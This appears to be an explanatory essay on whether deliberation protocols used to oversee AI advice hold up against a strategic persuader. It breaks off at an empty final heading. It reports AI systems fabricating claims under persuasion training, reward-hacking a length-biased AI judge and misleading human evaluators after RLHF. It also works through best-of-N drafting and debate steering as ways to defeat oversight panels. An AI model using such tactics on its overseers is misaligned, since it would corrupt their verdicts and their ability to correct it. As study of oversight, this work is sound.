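# Do deliberation protocols hold up against a persuader that knows the rules?

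## What deliberation protocols are and which errors they were built to stop

A deliberation protocol is a fixed procedure that a group follows to reach a verdict. It sets what the judges see, in what order, what criteria they use to score it and how their separate verdicts are combined. Juries, hiring panels, grant committees and reviewers of scientific papers all follow such procedures. A judge here is a person or AI model that gives a verdict in a particular case, and several judges form a panel.

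Most deliberation protocols are meant to prevent unintentional mistakes, such as changing standards halfway through a decision or going along with a majority despite private doubts. More recently, AI researchers have proposed protocols for the harder task of helping people judge arguments from AI systems that know more than they do. Such a system may learn the rules and exploit them, but the evidence for most of the usual components comes from settings where nobody was trying to exploit the protocol.

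### The usual parts

A panel can write a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted, before it sees the case. This is meant to keep its standards from shifting. Without one, a hiring committee that likes a candidate can decide after meeting her that experience matters more than qualifications, then decide the opposite for the next candidate without noticing the switch.

The largest body of evidence comes from job interviews. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a set scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) estimated that scores from structured interviews correlate with job performance at .42, against .19 for unstructured ones. Squaring those correlations shows that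 structured interviews predict about 18% of the variation in performance and unstructured ones about 4%. The field had long relied on higher estimates of .51 and .38. Sackett and colleagues lowered both because they thought earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers only observe the people they hire. The gap between the two kinds of interview is wider in the new estimates. The scoring scale doesn't account for all of that gap, since structured interviews also standardise the questions.

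*Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, reanalyses a large preregistered study by Charles Ebersole that tested commitment more cleanly. Parents and would-be parents read about research comparing home care with day care for children, some of it based on random assignment and some on statistical matching. They tended to fault whichever method had produced the result they disbelieved. Ebersole asked some of them to say beforehand which method they thought more valid, and in that group the effect of prior belief disappeared. The same paper also retested a more famous finding, reported by Uhlmann and Cohen in 2005, that people choosing a police chief redefined the job's criteria to suit the male applicant. In the new experiment, which had a larger sample, male evaluators favoured the women.

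Protocols collect private judgments before discussion to reduce conformity. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment from the 1950s, a subject had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after a row of confederates had all called out the same wrong answer. Subjects also answered wrongly on about a third of those trials. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33%. It fell to 25% when correct answers earned money, so carelessness explains some of the effect but not most of it. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists retell their classics, rightly notes that roughly 68% of the answers in Asch's critical trials stayed independent. An error rate of a third is still a serious defect for a panel, because people almost never get such a question wrong alone.

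People conform much less when they answer privately. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, cite a variant in which Asch let the subject answer privately. Conformity dropped from 43% to 12.5%, while people under no group pressure erred 1% of the time. In another comparison they review, it dropped from 58% to 33%. Privacy removes compliance, which means agreeing in public while thinking otherwise. It leaves acceptance, where the subject takes the others' answers as evidence and comes to believe them. In their own experiment, 21 women judged the shade of a grey square alongside three confederates, and the same people showed both compliance and acceptance.

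The subjects who answered privately in Asch's variant had still heard everyone else answer first. A protocol that collects scores before anyone speaks should therefore produce less conformity than the 12.5% in that variant, because there is not yet a majority to comply with or believe.

A devil's advocate is a person or model assigned to argue against the position the group favours. The role is meant to prevent groupthink, in which a close-knit group settles on a plan early and nobody voices the doubts that several members have. Asch's data suggest that one dissenter can have a large effect. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* reports that subjects contradicted a unanimous wrong majority two-thirds of the time, but 95% of the time when the consensus was merely above 80%, which is roughly what remains when one member of a small group dissents. This supports the devil's advocate only indirectly,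 because Asch's subjects had every reason to think the dissenter was sincere, whereas committee members know that the advocate is playing a part.

Some protocols also hide the source of a claim so that judges cannot defer to status. For example, a journal may remove authors' names from manuscripts to stop reviewers from excusing flaws in a famous professor's work that they would not excuse in a student's. The evidence for this kind of protocol is the weakest. The figure people usually quote comes from orchestras that auditioned musicians behind a curtain. Lumen Learning, a publisher of course texts, repeats the claim that the curtain made a woman 50% more likely to reach the finals. That figure concerns sex rather than status, and critics have questioned how firmly the underlying data support it. A more useful detail is that the sound of a woman's heels still gave her away, so the orchestras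 had to ask musicians to take their shoes off.

### Counting votes

The remaining part is a rule for combining the verdicts, usually a simple majority. It deals with individual mistakes, such as when a judge misreads a number or has a bad afternoon. It works because of the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who established it in the late 18th century.

Take five judges who must answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

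- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309

If five judges are each wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time. This is the panel's ordinary error rate, the share of wrong verdicts on cases that nobody has shaped to mislead it. The rate falls towards zero as the panel adds judges of the same quality.

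The theorem requires judges who are right more than half the time. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) points out that if they are right even slightly less than half the time, adding more judges drives the majority towards certain error. If five judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than any one of them alone.

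It also needs independence, meaning that one judge's mistake makes the next judge's neither more nor less likely. Real panels break this assumption. Suppose that in one case out of five the file contains a document that misleads every judge, and that in the other four each judge is right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right about 79% of the time instead of 84%, and adding judges can't lift it above 80%. Private scoring doesn't prevent this, because the judges are misled by the same document, not by one another.

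A majority vote also ignores differences in skill. Abramowitz and colleagues consider five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their majority vote is right 82% of the time, less often than the best expert alone. The optimal rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the expert's odds of being right, log(p/(1−p)). In this example the best expert's weight exceeds the other four combined, so that expert decides the outcome. But panels rarely know these percentages, and when one person decides, a persuader has to win over only that person. Equal votes are a reasonable default when a panel cannot tell in advance which member is the best judge.

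### Why AI oversight relies on human judges

The overseer of an AI system is the person or group who decides whether the system earns a reward in training or whether its advice goes into effect. A machine can check some outputs, such as a program that comes with tests. But no test can show, before the consequences arrive, whether a treatment plan is wise or a repair leaves enough margin of safety, so somebody has to read the argument and decide. If another AI model does that job, somebody still has to decide whether to trust that model. As AI systems improve, overseers spend more of their time on arguments they could not have produced and cannot fully check.

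Scalable oversight is the search for ways to let a weak judge evaluate a stronger system. In the usual setup, as *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the judge has good intentions, nobody yet trusts the system, and the judge's feedback is meant to make the system better behaved. Without help, the judge has little to go on beyond the system's reputation. Protocols are meant to give the judge better evidence by using the stronger system's own abilities. In debate, two persuaders argue for opposite answers before a judge, in the hope that the true answer is easier to defend. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own output.

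Simple versions of such help have had disappointing results. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about twenty minutes researching it online. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could have matched that score by accepting every answer. After their research, they were right on 74%, and those who also received a list of research questions, written by the model to help them check its answer, were right on 73%.

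Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after the twenty minutes of research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so concluded it must be correct. This is confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, and it appeared even though nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The model's research suggestions were also of limited help. On the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of them would help a layperson find the right answer.

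An earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had looked more encouraging because people who talked to a model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on the factual exam questions, participants did best when they talked to the model least. Each further turn of conversation was associated with slightly lower odds of a right answer. Plausibly, people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That is sensible in an exam, but it provides no oversight of a model more capable than the person, who would then defer on nearly everything. Recchia and colleagues caution that their own null results cover only the simple protocols they tried, and that full debates over several turns might do better.

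### The dam panel

Suppose a regional water authority owns an old earth dam that has begun to seep. Its AI adviser recommends injecting grout into the foundation and adding a drain on the downstream side, which would cost much less than rebuilding the damaged section. A panel of five must approve or reject the plan. Its members are two civil engineers, a geologist, the authority's head of finance and a representative of the town below the dam. None of them can rerun the adviser's seepage simulation, so they have to judge the adviser's argument.

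Before anyone opens the plan, the panel agrees on a rubric with six items, each worth 0 to 5 points:

1. The diagnosis fits the measurements taken at the dam.
2. The repaired dam keeps a safety margin in a major flood or earthquake.
3. The method has worked at comparable dams.
4. The plan includes monitoring that would reveal a failing repair early.
5. There is a workable fallback if the repair fails.
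6. The cost and schedule are realistic.

Each member then reads the plan and the adviser's written case alone and sends a private first score to a clerk. A score of 20 or more out of 30 counts as a vote to approve. When the panel meets, one of the five members, chosen by lot, acts as devil's advocate and argues for rejection, and the adviser may reply. All five members, including the advocate, then score the plan again in private, and a majority of at least three votes decides the outcome.

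The panel does not hide sources, so every member knows that the plan comes from the adviser and that the adviser has been right about other dams. If each member's first score is on the correct side 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of those first scores is correct 84% of the time. But their mistakes are probably related, because all five members have just read the same document by the adviser.

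## The argument that a persuader can win within the rules

The 84% figure for the dam panel is calculated by taking the adviser's document as given, even though the adviser chose what to put in it. A strategic persuader uses what it knows of the rules and the judges to pick the message most likely to win the verdict, whether or not that message is true. If the adviser is a strategic persuader, the members' shared mistakes are no longer a coincidence, because the adviser wrote the document to produce them.

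The adaptive-adversary objection is that a protocol's success against unintended errors does not show that it withstands a persuader who adapts to it. The objection's strength depends partly on what the persuader knows.

### What the persuader knows

An adviser that doesn't know the panel's procedure writes the most convincing case it can for the grout plan. Parts of that case may mislead, but the adviser can't tailor it to the rubric or the vote count. The panel's past record is then a decent guide to how well it will judge the case, provided that earlier advisers wrote in much the same way.

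An adviser that has read the rules knows the six items on the rubric, that a score of 20 out of 30 counts as a vote in favour, and that three votes make a majority. It can therefore win without persuading two of the five members. If it also knows the members, it can choose which two. The head of finance and the town's representative can't assess a seepage calculation, so the adviser might write for them and for whichever engineer has approved grouting before.

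An adviser that learns from repeated verdicts may start out knowing neither the rules nor the members. It submits plans to this panel or to similar ones, sees which pass, and then submits more plans like those.

Computer security has similar distinctions. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that all current machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to make them fail. A system that faces an AI overseer might know only roughly how the overseer evaluates things (black box), be able to query it and see its answers (grey box), or have its weights and source code (white box). The post warns against relying on secrecy, since human researchers have succeeded with many black-box attacks.

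People who know a committee's rules can exploit them without saying anything false. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, argued that the way a committee groups its options for voting strongly influences what it chooses, and that the effect is systematic enough to model. Both belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on its fleet of aircraft, and both had preferences about the result. Their later article, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), concludes that within a range of circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though Levine and Plott did not know how wide that range was.

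A small example shows how this can happen. Three people must choose between grouting the dam, rebuilding it and lowering the reservoir:

- the first prefers grouting to rebuilding, and rebuilding to lowering
- the second prefers rebuilding to lowering, and lowering to grouting
- the third prefers lowering to grouting, and grouting to rebuilding

Grouting beats rebuilding by two votes to one, rebuilding beats lowering, and lowering beats grouting. If the group votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the result, even though everyone votes sincerely. The dam adviser has a cruder version of this power, because it showed the panel only one plan.

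A persuader that learns from verdicts doesn't need such insight. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments that used an AI judge's feedback to train other models, including a critic. In early runs, the critic had no length limit, and it quickly came to dominate the game with long-winded critiques because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

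### Why intent is not required

The objection doesn't require an adversary that plans to deceive. When developers train a system on judges' approval, they reinforce whatever wins approval. If misleading paragraphs win it more often, training makes them more common, whether or not the system has anything like an aim to mislead. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that when an overseer's feedback trains the main system, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective. The adversary in that case may be a fairly simple process, such as the routine that adjusts a model's weights a little after each batch of examples.

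The most direct evidence comes from a courtroom game. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as the prosecutor in criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. An AI juror reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror, which started at 10%, the prosecutor made about one fabricated claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The prosecutor also adapted to its audience, using false information in 73% of games when trained against a neutral juror and in nearly all games when trained against the stubborn one.

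Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether some of these fabricated claims were facts about the case. Later versions of a model were worse than earlier ones at spotting the same fabrications, and the models made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial. So some of what looks like lying was closer to hallucination. The training had rewarded claims that worked, and the models had partly lost the ability to tell which ones were true.

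The juror in this experiment was a language model, so the results may not carry over to people. The prosecutor also won by breaking an unenforced rule to use only the evidence on file. For the purpose of measuring a protocol, any message that gets through counts as permitted, even if the instructions forbid it.

The best-known evidence on human judges is weaker than it first looked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on people's ratings. Human evaluators approved the models' outputs more often after this training, though the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on a reading task and 18.3 on a programming task.

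Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. They report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that, on the reading task, the reward model was never given the story the questions were about. The model in training was given too little of the story to work out the answer to about 87% of the questions, so it could learn little except how to sound right. When they reran one of the three settings with a newer model and gave both models the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reward hacking, in which the training score improves but the quality it is meant to measure does not, disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

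Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how often ordinary training leads systems to do so. Their rerun also suggests that the incentive is likely to be strong when the system can't earn approval by being right. Using judges who never saw the story is a flaw in a reading comprehension experiment, but a panel that can't rerun the seepage simulation is in much the same position.

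### Two error rates

To state the objection more precisely, let *x* be a case and *m* the message the judges read about it. Let *e(x, m)* be the probability that the protocol then gives the wrong verdict. *D* is the mix of cases that normally come up, *Q* is the mix of messages that ordinary authors write about them, and *M(x)* is the set of messages the protocol permits in case *x*.

- ordinary error rate = the average of *e(x, m)*, with *x* drawn from *D* and *m* from *Q*
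- worst-case error rate = the average over *x* in *D* of the maximum of *e(x, m)* over all *m* in *M(x)*

The worst-case error rate is at least as high as the ordinary rate, because a maximum is never smaller than an average, and it can be far higher. Suppose there are 50 possible arguments about each case, and ordinary authors use them equally often. If one argument misleads the panel every time and the others never do, the ordinary error rate is 2% and the worst-case rate is 100%.

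The definition assumes a persuader that always wants the wrong verdict, but an adviser that wants every plan approved does harm only when the plan is bad. Few real persuaders will find the best message every time. How far they get from the ordinary rate towards the worst case depends on what they know about the rules and the judges.

### The objection, premise by premise

1. Designers validate deliberation protocols on cases that nobody has shaped to mislead the judges.
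2. Even a well-validated protocol still makes some errors.
3. A capable persuader can find messages that cause those errors.
4. It can steer the case towards them.
5. Therefore, a protocol's measured reliability does not bound its reliability under persuasion.

The claim about validation is true of most of the evidence on rubrics and private scoring, but courts and AI research are exceptions. Lawyers have tried to win within the rules of court for centuries, and AI researchers now deliberately attack their AI judges. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), AI judges gave the same verdict when asked again and held firm when asked neutrally to reconsider, but they were much easier to reverse when someone challenged the verdict. They would have passed a test of repeatability alone. An adversarial test still gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, because a more capable persuader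 may succeed more often than the attacker tested.

Some errors remain, but a persuader may not be able to use them. No message reliably makes a judge tired or makes her misread a number, and a majority vote corrects many of the mistakes that result. To win within the rules, a persuader needs errors that depend on what the judges read. Some of the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment made such errors when they took the absence of contrary evidence as proof. A persuader could exploit that habit by choosing claims that are hard to look up.

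#### Finding the errors

A persuader can make up for a lack of insight with volume. Suppose that each argument the adviser might write has a 2% chance of misleading the panel, independently of the others. If it writes *N* arguments and can tell which of them would work, it fails only when all *N* are duds. It therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^*N*:

| Candidate arguments | Chance of misleading the panel |
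| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |

The adviser needs only 35 drafts to reach even odds, and an AI system can easily write that many. If the panel cuts its error rate to 0.2% per argument, the adviser can get back to roughly the same odds by writing ten times as many drafts.

This depends mostly on the adviser knowing which draft will work. If it has no idea, it has to send one at random, and it succeeds 2% of the time however many it wrote. Suppose instead that it tests its drafts on a simulated panel, which accepts 80% of the arguments that would mislead the real panel and 10% of those that wouldn't. Out of 1,000 drafts, 20 would mislead the real panel. The simulated panel accepts 16 of these, along with 98 that wouldn't work, so an adviser that sends one of these 114 succeeds about 14% of the time. That is seven times the rate for a random draft but far below 87%, and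 writing more drafts won't raise it. So it matters a great deal how well AI systems can predict what persuades people. An adviser that can resubmit after each rejection doesn't need to predict this, because it can test its drafts on the real panel.

The result also depends on the assumption that drafts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that in four cases out of five nothing the adviser writes could mislead the panel, while in the fifth each argument has a 10% chance of doing so. The average is still 2%, but a hundred drafts would succeed only 20% of the time, and no number of drafts could do better. Real panels probably fall somewhere between these two scenarios, since some plans are much easier to misjudge than others and drafts by the same author tend to be similar.

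*Universality and Security Amplification*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, sketches a way to make the remaining errors too hard for an attacker to exploit. Suppose people handle every sufficiently simple question safely, and a group can break any harder question down into simple ones. An attack that would fool one person then reaches the group's members only in harmless pieces, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. A group made up of such groups would be harder still to attack, and after enough rounds of this nesting, nobody could feasibly construct a working attack.

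The proposal works only if every hard question breaks down into strictly simpler ones, the simple ones are safe, and the group behaves well whenever its members do. These conditions are hard to meet in the dam example because whether the repair leaves enough margin depends on how the foundation, the drain and a flood interact. Five people who each check one part could approve every part and still miss the problem.

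#### Steering towards them

A protocol can fix the question so that a persuader can't change the subject, but the persuader still influences which smaller questions the judges have to answer along the way. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute made this point about debate in 2025. In the theory behind debate, the complete case for an answer is an enormous tree of sub-questions, and people judge only the ones at the tips. Assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions means little until someone specifies which set of questions the fraction refers to.

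Irving distinguishes two distributions of questions. The natural distribution is the questions that people normally receive. The induced distribution is the questions left for the judge at the end of a debate, once the debaters have been trained and play well. Suppose a judge is right on 9,900 out of 10,000 natural questions. If a debater learns to steer every dispute to one of the other 100, the judge will be wrong every time, even though her error rate on natural questions is still 1%.

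Developers can at least see the induced questions by watching what trained debaters ask, so they could test judges on those questions directly. But to score the judges, they would need to know the right answers. When a reader raised this problem, the reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers. Irving also proposes a debate protocol meant to tolerate a limited share of judge errors.

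There is some evidence that it is harder to move a judge to a chosen answer than to make it abandon the one it has. *Stability vs. Manipulability* found that challengers could get AI judges to abandon a verdict, especially by appealing to authority. But in a test that balanced which answer the challenger argued for, there was no net movement towards the challenger's target (the measured effect was −0.018, very slightly away from it). This is reassuring if a persuader wants one particular answer out of many, but less so for the dam panel, which can only approve or reject. An adviser that accepts every approval and challenges every rejection may only need to get the panel to abandon its verdict.

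#### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion follows for protocols that accept free text, but not for every protocol. Suppose the rules allow only *K* different messages and ordinary authors use each equally often. Each message, including the worst one, then makes up 1/*K* of the ordinary traffic, so the worst-case error rate is at most *K* times the ordinary rate. With three permitted messages and an ordinary error rate of 2%, a persuader can succeed at most 6% of the time. For a 2,000-word written case, *K* is so large that the limit is useless.

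Defenders of rules can still reply that rules can limit what a persuader says. The objection shows only that the usual evidence for a protocol can't rule out persuaders winning within the rules, not that they do win.

### Could a filter recognise manipulation?

One response is to screen messages before the judges see them. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, has been sceptical of this. Dai's December 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* distinguishes unintended corruption of human values from deliberate manipulation.

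In the unintended case, the AI is trying to help, without intending to deceive anyone. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. A helpful AI could put people in situations so unfamiliar that their values give more or less random answers. When asked a moral question, it could come up with a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

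In the deliberate case, someone uses an AI to change other people's values for their own benefit. Dai thought the attacker has the easier job. An attacker can easily check whether a target has adopted the desired view, so an AI has a clear signal to learn from. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it's unclear how to specify the difference.

One reader replied that people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice this sort of trick. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and that this often protects people from one another, but doubted that it would hold up against much stronger optimisation. The same doubt applies to a deliberation protocol, because it adds more checks of the same kind, such as a rubric that can contradict a gut feeling.

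Dai later raised the point with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. Christiano had imagined a future in which automated systems check most messages first and tell the recipient what effect each one is meant to have. Dai asked how such a system would handle an AI that impersonates someone and talks to Christiano, perhaps for years, to convert him to some ideology without being detected. Each message would look like part of a normal conversation about ethics.

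Dai suggested a possible filter that would learn what a person might naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds in ways nobody foresaw. The filter would treat them as compromised, and moral progress would depend on what such filters predicted people would say.

Christiano preferred to judge a message by its likely effects rather than try to work out whether the speaker had become malicious. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead, an equally capable defender can also predict that it will mislead. This directly answers the best-of-*N* calculation, because the panel's defender could flag the winning draft using whatever method the adviser used to pick it. Christiano also thought that legal liability or deposits could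 make attacks expensive even if defenders caught only some of them.

He conceded that there was a difficult case, in which the attacker samples several things that a person might plausibly say and always sends the one that best supports its conclusion. The defender sees only the message that is sent. It can tell that the message favours the conclusion, but it may not be able to tell whether an honest discussion would have gone the same way. A pattern of errors might give the attacker away over time, but only if someone discovers them. If eight errors are found and all eight favour the attacker's conclusion, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 256, assuming that an honest error is equally likely to favour either side.

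Christiano thought that this difficulty could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender does not. Dai worried about philosophical claims, where a person and their AI might both be unable to find the mistake. An overseer can also be unable to find the mistake in an ordinary technical claim. On the dam panel, only the adviser can run the seepage simulation, so a filter without access to it would have to judge the adviser's claims from the same document as everyone else.

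## How well persuaders find what moves people

An adviser that writes a hundred drafts gains little unless it can tell which one will work. The adaptive-adversary objection assumes that a capable persuader can pick it out reasonably well. Psychologists have tested this assumption in simple games where the influencer must follow fixed rules, and newer experiments have measured how much AI systems shift people's opinions in conversation.

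### Steering choices under an equal-rewards rule

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to steer people's choices. A participant chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward, but never sees what the other option would have paid. The designer tries to make participants favour one option, the target, by deciding on which trials each option pays. Each must pay on exactly 25 trials, so the designer can't just make the target pay more often.

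The rule still allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules, the number of ways to place 25 rewards among 100 trials, squared because there are two sides. Dan and Loewenstein tested schedules on a simulated participant that keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each side is and usually picks the side with the higher estimate. A common-sense schedule, with the target's rewards at the start and the other side's at the end, got the simulated participant to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for the participant's way of learning got 64%, and one that also reacted to each choice got 70%. When they optimised for a different theory of how people learn, the figure fell to 52% or 53%, hardly better than chance.

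The organisers then tried the entries on 3,521 real people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe their winning entry, which got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. They based it on a guess that people like patterns rather than on a model fitted to data. The algorithm rewarded the target side at regular, slowly lengthening intervals until the participant tried the other side, which stopped the pattern. It mostly placed the other side's rewards on trials where she seemed likely to stay with the target, so she seldom found them.

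This cost the participants money. Those who split their choices about evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. The next most effective method appears to have been a schedule fixed in advance, which trailed by only about 5 points. So a designer who knew the rules and had a good general idea of how people behave could get most of the effect without watching anyone's choices.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search using the same task. They first trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people until it could predict what a person would choose next. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network towards the target. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, they chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary typically rewarded the target until a person had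 settled on it, then used up the other side's rewards while the person wasn't choosing that side.

The neural network serves the same purpose as the simulated panel on which the dam adviser might test its drafts. The adversary scored 76.4% against the network and 70% against people, so about three-quarters of its advantage over chance remained with real participants. Training against a wrong model was much less useful, as an adversary trained against the simple running-estimate learner scored only 58% against the network that imitated people.

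Two further experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues are closer to what an adviser might do. In one, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, a tenth of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it saw none of the responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people were more likely to make mistakes. This weakens the defence that a persuader can't use mistakes caused by tiredness. Although an adviser can't make a judge tired, it can put the weakest step of its argument late in a long document, where a tired judge is more likely to miss it.

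The other experiment was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person could give the adversary up to 20 units, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the adversary decided how much to give back. When the experimenters trained it to maximise its own takings, it repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut back sharply and repaid nothing in the last. The dam panel knows that its adviser has been right about other dams, but that record does not distinguish an honest adviser from one that has learned to build trust before exploiting it.

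None of these games involved an argument. The participants chose between squares for a cent at a time and had no reason to suspect that anyone was steering them. The results show that an influencer can follow a rule that appears fair and still shift choices by 20 points, but they don't show how far an influencer could shift choices when people can discuss what they are being told.

### Persuasion in conversation

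*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

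| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

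Most of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A panel could adopt a similar limit. The restriction reduced the AI's effect by about 30%, but the AI still moved people by almost 10 points, roughly as much as the best human group.

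The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

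The AI was instructed to pile up facts because that strategy had worked best in earlier experiments. Those experiments tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less. This suggests that a persuader needn't know the members of a panel personally, provided somebody has tested what works on people like them.

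### The cost in accuracy

In the same 2025 experiments, which checked 466,769 claims for accuracy, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the flawed 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

In the same experiment, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the training had not rewarded the models for explaining themselves well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. An overseer who rewards only what convinces her could therefore choose the less accurate of two systems.

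Policy questions rarely have a correct answer, so a shift in opinion isn't necessarily an error. Conspiracy theories are a better test because errors are easier to identify. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) presented 3,996 Americans with AI models that argued for or against a conspiracy theory each person was unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

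The same paper also found that later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and that instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But that instruction worked on models that followed it. A panel can't assume that a strategic persuader would follow it, so the panel would need a way to check the persuader's claims.

### Why real-world effects look smaller

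AI persuaders have had strong results in experiments but no visible effects outside them yet. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, we should be seeing its influence by now, and finds no evidence of it.

A field experiment supports this view. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Since chatbots can't force anyone to sit through such a conversation, the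 paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

That seems right for elections, but it is less reassuring for an oversight panel. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, whereas the dam panel meets to consider the adviser's case. The experiment also changed both how openly the chatbot argued and how much attention its argument got, so it can't show that concealment itself weakens persuasion. The open conversation looks more like what happens in front of a panel than the covert one does.

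Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This helps if the judges can revisit their verdict, but not much if they vote the same afternoon and the contractor starts pouring grout the next week.

### Labels and warnings

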